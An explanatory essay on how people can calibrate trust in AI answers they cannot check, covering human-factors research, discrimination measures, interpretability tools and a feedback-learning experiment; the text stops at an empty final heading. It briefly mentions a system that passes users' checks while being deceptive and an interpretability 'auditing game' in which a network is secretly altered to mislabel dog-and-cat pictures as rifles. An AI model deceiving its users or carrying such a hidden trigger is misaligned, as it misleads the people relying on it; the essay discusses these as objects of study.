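# Learning to trust AI outputs that people cannot check

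## What it means to trust an AI in proportion to its reliability

AI systems now answer questions about medicine, software and science for people who often cannot tell whether the answers are right. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that users cannot follow how they get from a question to an output. Many of their outputs are also uncheckable, meaning that users cannot tell at the time of use whether they are correct, by inspecting either the result or the reasoning. Users must still decide how far to trust the system. Calibrated trust matches how often the system is right in cases of that kind. One proposal is that long use and good visual tools could give people an intuition for when such answers are right, meaning a quick judgement based on experience, without explicit reasons.

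### Origins in human-factors research

The idea of calibrated trust predates chatbots by decades. It comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, where it was applied mostly to pilots and plant operators. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, credit it to a 1987 paper by Muir and describe it as trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do. In experiments that followed Muir's paper, operators of a simulated process-control plant based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it didn't harm the plant's overall performance.

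The usual terms for the two opposite failures come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the research, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

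Misuse can come about through automation bias or complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. Complacency is checking a system less when it has usually been right.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's expectation that a system's output is correct. Reliance is acting on the output, whether or not the person says they trust it. Lee and See distinguish the two because other factors besides trust affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because doing so is not worth the effort. Someone with a deadline and no other source may also act on an answer they only half believe.

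A questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of how much people rely on an AI, and a log of the answers they accepted is weak evidence of how much they trust it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs and under-reliance means rejecting right ones, and the same person can do both in one afternoon.

### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A user expects it to be right 90% of the time and accepts every answer. This expectation matches the assistant's overall accuracy, but the user catches none of the ten errors. The user lacks discrimination, the ability to tell a system's right outputs from its wrong ones.

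Two rates show this lack. The hit rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that a person judges correct, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its incorrect outputs that the person judges correct. Psychologists have long used these rates to study perception, and Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, apply them to people who judge whether an AI is correct. The table compares the user above with two others who face the same 100 answers.

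| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Rejects ten at random (average result) | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Rejects twenty that look suspect | 78 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 87% | 20% |

The user who rejects ten answers at random has matched 90% reliance to 90% reliability but gained nothing, catching one error and discarding nine right answers. Discrimination is zero whenever a user rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, as this one does. Only the user who rejects suspect answers shows any discrimination, avoiding eight errors but discarding twelve right answers. That trade is worthwhile only if accepting an error does more than one and a half times as much harm as discarding a right answer, which is surely true for a drug dose but may not be for a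 restaurant tip.

Expected calibration error puts a number on calibration. A researcher sorts the outputs into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group between how often the system was right and how often people thought it was, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert a_m - p_m \rvert$$

Here *n* is the total number of outputs, *n<sub>m</sub>* the number in group *m*, *a<sub>m</sub>* the system's actual accuracy in that group and *p<sub>m</sub>* its perceived accuracy. Suppose the assistant marks 60 of its 100 answers "high confidence" and gets 57 of them right (95%), and marks the other 40 "low confidence" and gets 33 right (82.5%). A user who expects 90% accuracy throughout is off by 5 points in the high group and 7.5 in the low one. The weighted average error is 6 points, even though the assistant's overall accuracy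 is 90%. Calibration therefore depends on how finely someone divides the cases. Lee and See make a similar point about machines with several functions, where a person's trust may follow the capability of each function at each moment or reflect a single impression of the whole machine.

Studies also define perceived accuracy differently. Li and Steyvers use the share of outputs that participants judged correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use the probability of correctness that participants stated, and group the answers by it. The user who expects 90% and accepts everything has an error of ten points on the yes-or-no version and zero on the stated-probability version. Comparing expected calibration error across experiments therefore requires checking which version the researchers used.

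When people state probabilities, discrimination is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a question and a language model's explained answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects. Their AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all since superseded). The models' internal confidence, which participants never saw, had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. So the models held usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but little of it reached the people reading the explanations.

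Even at the models' level of discrimination, filtering out errors means losing many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) first describes a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated but its confidence is useless for finding errors. The paper then simulates a more realistic model that is well calibrated, wrong on 25% of questions, and has an AUC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, that model has to discard 52% of its right ones. At an AUC of 0.85, the top of the range the paper found in published work on factual questions, the loss is still about 28%. The simulated model filters its own answers, but much the same arithmetic applies to a person who filters by feel, and at an AUC of 0.6 the loss would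 be larger.

Talk of over-reliance also obscures weak discrimination. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as how often a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. Under this definition, a person over-relies when they follow the AI more often in such cases than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. The paper then divides the person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. It finds discrimination loss by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person does.

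The framework was applied to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI more than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little, and most of the loss was discrimination loss. Advice to trust the AI less would have recovered almost none of the loss. The framework assumes that people can form their own answer before they see the AI's, which someone facing a question beyond their competence may be unable to do.

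### Four reasons an output cannot be checked

Sometimes people could check an AI's output, but doing so would take too long. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied the long research reports that AI agents write from searches of the literature. Verifying one claim in such a report can take hours, and a report may hold hundreds of claims. The researchers asked PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, and hid among the claims some whose status was already known, four in five of them with a planted error. Unassisted, the specialists were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims. Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which experts judged evidence that AI agents had put forward. The experts had been able to judge the claims all along, but lacked the time and attention to do it alone. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this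 to become normal in work with AI, because the cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. They note that the first widely adopted systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

Delay is a different obstacle, because extra money does little to bring an outcome forward. A ten-year forecast may be easy to score, but only after the ten years have passed. Catalini and colleagues identify slow feedback and the limits of human cognition as bounds on how far the cost of verification can fall. Delay also makes it harder to learn from the outcome, because by the time it arrives, the user may have forgotten what made the answer look convincing, and the vendor may have replaced the system that gave it.

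Other outputs are beyond the user's ability to check. A patient given the raw evidence for a diagnosis might be unable to judge it even after a month, though a specialist might do so in minutes. Checking is harder still when no specialist can judge the output either. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the post-comprehension regime, in which people can no longer reliably set questions hard enough to separate the best models, supply the correct answers or evaluate a complete solution. People may still be able to check parts of an answer. For example, they may be unable to certify a whole 50-page proof but able to decide whether one disputed step follows from the step before. Marro and colleagues build on this with a procedure in which AI critics allege specific errors and people rule on the allegations. They acknowledge that a confirmed error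 shows the answer is wrong, but that a lack of confirmed errors doesn't show it is right. Software that checks formal proofs helps, but somebody must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

Finally, there may be no agreed truth to find. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives this a mathematical form. He defines a task's reliability ceiling *R\** as the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve, and divides the shortfall in two:

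$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

*δ<sub>r</sub>* is uncertainty that more information would remove, and *δ<sub>u</sub>* is uncertainty that no information would remove, because the right output depends on taste or values with no fixed answer. Arithmetic and formal proofs have neither. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have only the removable kind, since a further search or test could settle them. Creative writing and open-ended advice have the permanent kind. When advice depends on values in this way, there is no definite "correct" output against which to calibrate a user's expectations. Researchers can still measure whether users liked the advice, but that is different from whether it was correct. Most real advice involves both kinds of uncertainty. Whether to take a job abroad, for example, depends partly on values and partly on tax law.

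### Checking the answer, the reasoning or the source

"Checking an AI" can mean any of three activities, and they support different conclusions. The most direct is checking the answer itself. Anyone can confirm a completed Sudoku from the grid without knowing how it was solved, but few tasks are this easy to check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers, contrasts Sudoku with factual recall, where verifying an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. A person who asks an AI for a fact they don't know therefore can't check the answer unless they can look it up elsewhere.

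A user can also check the reasoning offered for an answer. This can expose errors that are not visible in the answer alone, but it is an indirect test, because valid steps from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion and a bad argument can still reach a true one. If the system is opaque, the user also cannot be sure that the reasoning shown had much to do with producing the output.

The remaining option is to check the general reliability of the source. Lee and See list three kinds of information that support trust in a machine: its performance, meaning its record; its process, meaning how it works; and its purpose, meaning what its designers built it to do. When a system is opaque, users have to rely mostly on its record, and compiling one requires ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the AI. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that any method of estimating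 a system's calibration error without ground truth will, on some systems, be wrong by at least half of the full scale on average, however capable the evaluator and however many outputs it examines. This applies even when a second AI grades the first. The theorem covers only the worst case and doesn't establish how accurate such methods are on ordinary systems, but a user without ground truth has no guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

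If an AI has answered 90 of 100 questions correctly, a user can reasonably be about 90% confident in its next answer to a question of the same kind. But that record doesn't help the user tell which ten answers were wrong. To do that, the user needs a cue that varies from one answer to the next, and evidence from questions with known answers that the cue correlates with correctness.

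## The case for trust through use and visual tools

Chess players already trust engines whose moves they cannot explain. In *The Legibility Problem*, an essay on AI in science, Matthew Carter (2026) attributes this trust to the engines' clear superiority over people. He expects scientists to face a similar choice about whether to trust AI systems once those systems produce findings in concepts that don't match human ones. But people can see a chess engine's superiority in the games it wins, and there may be no such clear test for a scientific claim or a piece of medical advice. The hope is that long practice with a system, helped by pictures of what it is doing, would give people another way to judge whether to trust it.

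That hope draws on four arguments, two about looking inside a model and two about interacting with it from the outside. None of them includes the claim that experienced users can sense when an answer they cannot check is right.

### Interfaces that give people new things to think with

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen distinguish two ways of using a computer. People can give it a problem and take back the answer, or they can gain from it new objects and operations to think with, as earlier generations did from maps and algebra. For example, a practised Photoshop user plans an edit in terms of layers and clone stamps, which nobody could have done before such software existed. Carter and Nielsen argue that a good interface to the representations inside an AI model can extend thought in the same way.

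Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A letter on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe. The tool contains a neural network that draws the whole letter from only 40 numbers, known as latent variables. The network learned this compact description from more than 50,000 fonts, and a different choice of the 40 numbers gives a different font. To make a font bolder:

1. The user picks some bold fonts and some that are not bold.
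2. The tool averages the latent variables of each group.
3. It subtracts the plain average from the bold average, which gives a "bolding vector".
4. It adds some of this vector to the latent variables of the font that the user wants to change, and the network draws the result.

In symbols, with *z* for a font's latent variables and *b* for the bolding vector:

$$b = \bar z_{\text{bold}} - \bar z_{\text{plain}}, \qquad z_{\text{new}} = z + \alpha b$$

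The number *α* sets how bold the result is. (The real tool uses a slightly more complicated kind of addition that keeps all the vectors the same length.) The user never has to define boldness. The user can make a serif control the same way, from five to ten fonts with serifs and as many without.

The tool does more than thicken letters. Adding pixels around the edges of a capital A soon fills in the enclosed gap at the top. The tool keeps the gap open by moving the crossbar down and thickening the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones. Professional designers often do the same because it makes the letter easier to read. Nobody programmed this rule into the tool, which learned it from training examples. A person who uses the tool for long enough might absorb the rule and begin to see letters a little as a designer does. Carter and Nielsen report no experiment on users, though, so it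 is unclear how many people would absorb it, or how quickly.

Carter and Nielsen also warn that the method can reproduce bias in the training data. Applied to pictures of faces, it yields a "smile vector", and in some models, adding this vector makes a face look more feminine as well as happier, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures. A user who learned what a smile is from this tool would learn the error too. Carter and Nielsen think people can often correct such a bias once they know of it, but finding it takes careful auditing, and they didn't know how to make sure that an audit had found everything.

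In both examples the user can see the result. The font tool's faults are visible too. It leaves the tail off many capital Qs, and heavy bolding roughens the edges and wears away the serifs. Carter and Nielsen judge such tools by whether they help people think and create in new ways. They don't claim that mastering a tool qualifies anyone to certify its output. They call an AI that answers questions an oracle, and their essay is mostly about the alternative.

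A representation that seems strange at first can be worth persisting with. When Richard Feynman presented his diagrams of particle interactions at a workshop in 1948, he mystified physicists who had just acclaimed Julian Schwinger's more conventional algebra. As they came to understand the diagrams, they found them more powerful than the algebra. But the two methods were mathematically equivalent, so physicists could check the diagrams against the algebra instead of relying on their growing familiarity with them. The user of an opaque system may have no equivalent method to check against.

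### The telescope and the microscope

Chris Olah, who later led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, compares a neural network to a telescope in *Visualizing Representations* (2015). A network turns raw data into an internal representation that is easier to work with, and software can flatten that representation into a two-dimensional map on which similar items lie close together. Olah's map of Wikipedia has large regions for sports, music and films, with tennis as a small area within sports. The map reveals something about the network but perhaps more about Wikipedia, much as an astronomer learns a little about the telescope and a great deal about the stars. Kohli (2026), of Google DeepMind, also calls AI a telescope, one for scanning enormous quantities of data.

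Olah extends the comparison to faults. A good telescope fades from its user's awareness, he writes, but a scratch on the lens is highly visible. In his example, a map of the representations inside an English-to-French translation network surprised its makers by showing that the network grouped sentences mainly by their first word. This didn't show that the translations were bad. Olah suggested, for instance, that the network might have been concentrating on the first word because it was about to translate it, but finding out would take further work.

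Unlike a scratch, a lens fault that shifted every star slightly would leave the image clean, and an observer would need a star chart or another telescope to detect it. Olah similarly says that most of what researchers learn about networks this way comes from unexpected behaviour or from comparing representations. People can recognise behaviour as unexpected only if they already know roughly what to expect, so the method works best in subjects they know well, where they need it least.

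Olah also acknowledged that turning complex data into something people can see usually discards all but its crudest features, which he likened to reducing a photograph to its average colour. He thought neural networks could help by reorganising the data first, but said he had no idea how anyone would optimise a representation for the human brain.

Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, describes a more ambitious plan called microscope AI, though he cautions that the post is his own interpretation of what Olah believes. Researchers would train a model to predict some body of data, use interpretability tools (methods for working out what happens inside a model) to find out what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. In Hubinger's example, an ordinary user of Google Translate gets translations, whereas a microscope would give access to all the knowledge of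 language that the program implicitly contains. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act directly in the world.

A working microscope would remove much of the need to trust a model's answers, because people would rely on knowledge that they could state and test. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, gives a recent example on its *Life Sciences* page. Researchers examined the internals of a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples, and found that patterns in the lengths of DNA fragments dominated its decisions. They used this finding to build a simpler classifier that people could interpret, and it also worked on an independent group of patients. That last test is the main reason to believe the finding, which would otherwise be an interesting hypothesis about what the model had picked up.

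Microscope AI also depends on people being able to understand what they find. By Hubinger's account, Olah thought that very simple models are easy to understand, but that somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. More powerful models have clearer concepts again, and he had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to last until models reached roughly human-level performance, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien". Hubinger was more hopeful because AI systems might help the human inspector keep up, though the inspector would then have to decide whether to trust those systems.

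If Olah was right, the tools would work least well on systems that surpass human experts, where people most often face answers they can't check. Researchers already report a version of this problem when studying the insides of biological models. *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* (2026) reports that current biological knowledge limits what people can recognise in such a model, so they may miss the parts that correspond to mechanisms biologists haven't yet described well.

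### Running the system and seeing how it does

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that being able to run a black-box system at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that interpretability is neither. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, without knowing how the machines work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand and gradually learn to trust the device.

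Shen's argument depends on his definitions. To trust an AI is to expect it to meet some stated requirement, such as accuracy on a certain kind of patient. To evaluate that trust is to estimate, from evidence about the system's behaviour, how likely it is to succeed. He then sets out a ladder of access:

- **Level 0:** the person doesn't know that the system exists.
- **Level 1:** the person knows of it but has only limited ability to run it.
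- **Level 2:** the person can run it at will, without seeing inside.
- **Level 3:** the person can run it at will and can also see how it works.

Someone at level 2 can try the system on any task and any data, which is enough to collect the evidence the estimate requires. Level 3 adds only a view of the system's internals, which the estimate does not need.

To show that inspection is not sufficient either, Shen imagines a person who can inspect a system but not run it. Inspection might be enough for a short program with a simple job. But engineers still test complicated programs after reading the code, and medicine requires trials of a drug however convincing the theory behind it. Nobody can determine how some programs behave without running them. Shen concludes that complex systems have to be run because inspection alone is not enough.

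He qualifies this by noting that testing can take enormous effort and that being able to test a system doesn't make it trustworthy. He also points out that looking inside a system can expose a weakness with little effort. One image classifier used spoons as its evidence for chocolate sauce, and anyone who learns this can predict, without assembling a large test set, that it may fail on pictures of sauce with no spoon.

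A more serious difficulty is that scoring the answers requires knowing the correct ones. Shen defines a task as something that a computer can measure about the system's behaviour, so his proof assumes that scoring is possible. The pacemaker patient can count their pulse, but a user who cannot check the answers has no comparable measurement. Shen also discusses requirements that nobody can test directly, where people have to infer from related evidence whether the system meets them, but he treats direct testing as the stronger basis for trust.

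Many users also lack the access that the argument requires. Shen assigns level 1 to a researcher who uses a closed model through a web app with usage limits. Even if he is right about everything else, his argument supports learning by use and gives visual tools only a minor, optional part. Carter, Nielsen and Olah value visual tools for reasons that have little to do with trusting answers.

### Questioning the system as one would a person

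In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, who works on mathematical genomics, recommend building trust in AI the way people build trust in each other. People trust colleagues without inspecting the roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections in their brains. They ask for reasons and clarification, pose hypothetical cases and build trust over repeated exchanges. With AI, a user might ask what the system would say if an assumption changed, compare its answers to related questions, or confront it with something it said the day before. Chater and Myers want this questioning to continue throughout a system's use, not just during safety tests before its release.

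Chater and Myers accept that an AI's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, but reply that human explanations have a similar flaw. Decades of psychological research suggest that people often make up plausible reasons after the fact because they have no conscious access to what drove their choice. On this view, people get along because they test one another's explanations rather than simply believing them.

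Chater and Myers acknowledge that the comparison has limits. People share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and the experience of having a body, so one person can make reasonable guesses about another's goals and beliefs. *Interactive explainability*, a paper that develops the same idea, proposes that AI systems need only be as explainable as people. But this depends on "mutual understanding" between the system and the questioner, including shared background beliefs, and current systems are far from achieving that, according to the paper. People also have other reasons to trust each other. For example, a patient who questions a surgeon before an operation usually knows that the surgeon has a licence and a record of earlier operations.

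Chater and Myers warn that a capable system could pass all their checks and still be unreliable, or even deceptive. Experiments are needed to measure how well passing a check predicts a correct answer. The checks do at least give users a possible cue to reliability that varies from one answer to the next.

### Three things that use might teach

People who say they have developed a feel for an AI system may have learned how often it is right, may have learned its concepts and so be able to judge its answers themselves, or may simply have got used to it. These could feel the same to the user, but each would need different evidence to justify trust.

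The pacemaker patient **learns how often the system is right**. To show that users of an AI do too, researchers would have to find that experienced users' expectations are closer to the system's real accuracy than newcomers' are, for each kind of question and on answers they haven't seen before. Users would need to see many known outcomes to learn this. If a system has been right 18 times out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 70% to 97%. With 90 right out of 100, the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%. A user who has seen 100 outcomes spread evenly over five kinds of question has only 20 for each kind.

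Someone who knew these rates still couldn't tell which answers within each kind were wrong. When people can't check the answers, someone would also have to show that the accuracy measured on checkable questions holds for uncheckable ones.

**Learning the system's concepts.** This claim requires evidence that users can predict how the system will treat new inputs, which would show that they have grasped its concepts. It also requires evidence that they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than people who know only its record, which would show that the concepts are a guide to the truth. Prediction is not enough because a user of the smile vector could foresee exactly what the tool would do to a face and still have a false idea of what a smile is.

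The "auditing game" that Hubinger describes, which Olah's team used to measure its progress, comes close to the right test. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then has to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Success would show that an expert can use the tools to find a fault they know is there, but an ordinary user first has to notice that something is wrong.

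If users did learn a system's concepts this well, they could check its answers. They would have become experts of a kind, which is roughly what Carter and Nielsen hope for and the goal of microscope AI. Chess suggests that people can get partway there. Matthew Carter reports that top grandmasters, who study the engines' lines extensively, are stronger than any earlier generation. Yet the best engines still often play in ways that nobody fully understands.

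Familiarity with an AI system makes it quicker and less tiring to use. That is a benefit, but the feeling of ease is a reason to trust the system only if it is stronger with right answers than with wrong ones. Repeated use alone gives no reason to expect that, because right and wrong answers appear on the same screen in the same confident prose.

Shen cites research finding that people tend to start out too optimistic about automation and base their trust more on its performance as they become familiar with it. Trust between people tends to develop in the opposite direction, from reliability towards faith. This research is somewhat reassuring about machines whose failures users can see, but less so about a system that converses like a person and whose mistakes users may never discover.

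An experiment could distinguish the three kinds of learning by giving people a system that is worse than they expect and letting them use it for a long time. The table shows the result each kind of learning would produce.

| What users have learned | Trust in the disappointing system | Ability to tell right answers from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How often it is right | Falls to match its accuracy on each kind of question | Improves between kinds of question but not within one |
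| Its concepts | Falls most where those concepts mislead | Improves within a kind of question as well |
| Only familiarity | Stays the same or rises | Doesn't improve |

A system that performs better than people expect would be a poor choice for this experiment, because trust could rise in all three cases. For the same reason, long-time users' confidence in a good product is weak evidence that they have learned anything about when it is right.

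## How experience calibrates trust when outcomes are known

The most direct way for people to learn when an AI is right is to judge its answers and then find out whether each one was correct. Li and Steyvers tested how much this outcome feedback can teach people who have no other way to check. They recruited 200 people online and showed each of them 50 one-second animations of moving coloured dots. After each animation, an AI named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence as a percentage, rounded to the nearest ten. The participant judged whether the AI was correct, immediately saw whether that judgement was right, and earned one cent if it was.

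Each colour always had the same number of dots, so participants couldn't do better by looking harder. The AI was a simulation that the researchers set to be right half the time, so anyone who accepted every answer would score about 50%. Only the AI's stated confidence could indicate whether an answer was right, and participants had to discover for themselves how confidence related to accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of that relationship.

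| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Best rule for accepting an answer | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

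Participants became better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just trusting it more or less overall. In the standard condition, the share of right answers they accepted rose from 72% to 90%, while the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 48% to 18%. In the overconfident condition, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. The median participant finished the whole experiment in about nine minutes.

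The reversed condition was much harder. Participants had to learn that high confidence was a bad sign, and 44% did not. In the other conditions, fewer than 15% failed to learn. The researchers counted participants as having learned if they were more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials. So the final average of 69% in the reversed condition combines people who had worked out the rule with people who did little better than guessing.

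### How one mistake changes a person's expectations

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model in which each person's view of the AI consists of two numbers. Baseline trust, *b*, is how favourably the person views the AI whatever confidence it states. Confidence sensitivity, *w*, is how much a change in stated confidence changes the person's expectation. If the AI states confidence *c* on trial *t*, the person's perceived probability *v* that it is correct is given by:

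$$\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t} = b_t + w_t \log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

Both sides are in log odds, a scale on which 50% is 0, 80% is about 1.39 and 20% is about −1.39. A person with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value. A person with *w* = 0 ignores it, and one with a negative *w* treats high confidence as a warning.

After each trial, the person compares the outcome *g* (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with what they expected. The difference is the prediction error, *δ* = *g* − *v*, and it changes both numbers:

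$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_b\,\delta_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_w\,\delta_t \log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The learning rates, *α*, set how much one surprise changes each number. Psychologists have used similar rules since the 1970s to describe how animals learn to associate a signal with a reward.

The average participant's estimated starting values in the model were *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. Suppose the AI states 80% confidence and is wrong, and both learning rates are 0.18 (an illustrative value).

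1. The person's expectation in log odds is 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.386 = 1.556, or about 83%.
2. The prediction error is 0 − 0.826 = −0.826.
3. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.826 = 0.451.
4. Confidence sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.826 × 1.386 = 0.484.
5. The next time the AI states 80%, the expectation is 0.451 + 0.484 × 1.386 = 1.122, or about 75%.

One confident mistake therefore lowers the AI's perceived accuracy at that level of confidence by about seven points. A correct answer would have raised it by only about one point, because the person expected the AI to be right. The same mistake also raises perceived accuracy for answers given with 20% confidence, from about 41% to 45%, because the person now thinks stated confidence means less. Enough mistakes like this can push *w* below zero, as the reversed condition required.

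People who learned the reversed rule finished with an average *w* of −2.15, while those who didn't finished at 0.01. The second group had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but never came to treat it as a bad one, so they ignored a cue that would have let an ideal observer judge 97% of the answers correctly. According to the fitted model, the groups differed mainly in how strongly they revised their view of the confidence signal after the AI was wrong. The learning rate for *w* was 0.50 among learners and 0.015 among the rest. Both groups initially expected high confidence to be a good sign, and they adjusted baseline trust at similar rates.

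In the overconfident condition, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 while confidence sensitivity rose. Participants thus learned to discount the AI's confidence overall but to pay more attention to changes in it. This is a fairly sophisticated adjustment for a nine-minute task, though it is inferred from a model that matched only about 75% of individual judgements.

The task also made learning relatively easy. Before rounding, the stated confidence in the first three conditions had an almost perfect AUC of 0.998, while the internal confidence of the language models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. If the cue were that weak and the AI were right half the time, even a perfect learner would judge only about 70% of answers correctly, assuming that confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell-shaped distributions of equal width. Learning would probably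 be slower too, because the feedback would often contradict the cue. Li and Steyvers studied only one session with immediate feedback, and they expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or absent, conditions that other researchers have tested.

### When intuition deserves trust

Psychologists studied the conditions for this kind of learning long before anyone applied them to AI. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition often works. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found they agreed on most of the substance.

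One account treats skilled intuition as recognition, in which something about a situation brings stored knowledge to mind. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they had been using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. So an intuition can be sound even if the person who has it can't explain it, but there must be real signs for it to draw on.

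Kahneman and Klein conclude that two conditions are necessary for people to develop skilled intuition. The environment must be regular, with stable relationships between recognisable cues and what happens next. People also need prolonged practice with rapid, clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where a skilled player makes better bets but loses many of them. Long-term political forecasting, by contrast, appears to lack this regularity. In a study that followed experts' forecasts for years, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

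A strong feeling of being right is not enough to make a judgment trustworthy. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. Similarly, a strong feeling about an AI's answer is useful evidence only if the AI's errors come with recognisable signs and the person has had the chance to learn them.

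Li and Steyvers built both conditions into their experiment. A person who asks a chatbot many kinds of questions may have neither, because its errors may have no common sign and the person may never discover most of them. An update can also remove a pattern that the user has spent months learning.

Kahneman and Klein also argue that people usually find simple, reliable cues if they get enough rapid feedback, but that statistical methods are better at detecting weak cues and using them consistently. If only weak cues reveal an AI's errors, a program that adjusts the AI's stated confidence to match its past results may well predict those errors better than an experienced user with access to the same results.

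Skill is also narrower than people think. Auditors who are expert with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud, and both they and their clients may struggle to tell where their expertise ends. Similarly, a programmer who has learned when to doubt an AI's code could wrongly assume they can also judge its legal advice.

### Feedback that misleads

People can learn the wrong lesson even from prompt, clear feedback. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early-twentieth-century physician in New York who became known for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms were obvious. He made his diagnoses by feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

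Hogarth calls a learning environment "wicked" when feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful and the cases people learn from match the cases to which they apply the lesson. AI systems can easily create wicked environments. If an AI rates a borrower as risky and the bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, the borrower becomes more likely to default, and the rating looks more accurate than it was.

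Perhaps more often, people see only part of the evidence. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores and so never sees how the others would have performed. AI users do something similar when they discard answers that look wrong. Suppose a user accepts 80 of an AI's 100 answers, and 78 of those turn out to be right. The user sees a success rate of 97.5% and concludes that they are excellent at spotting bad answers. If 12 of the 20 discarded answers were also right, most of the user's rejections were mistakes, but they have no way to discover this.

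More experience may not solve the problem. Random errors tend to average out as cases accumulate, but additional filtered cases are missing the same kinds of outcomes as the earlier ones. Hogarth and colleagues recommend building kind environments, and report that people who learned from simulated outcomes made quite accurate judgements on problems that people usually get wrong. For AI users, this could mean practising on questions with known answers and seeing the outcome for every answer, including those they reject.

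### When feedback leaves stated beliefs unchanged

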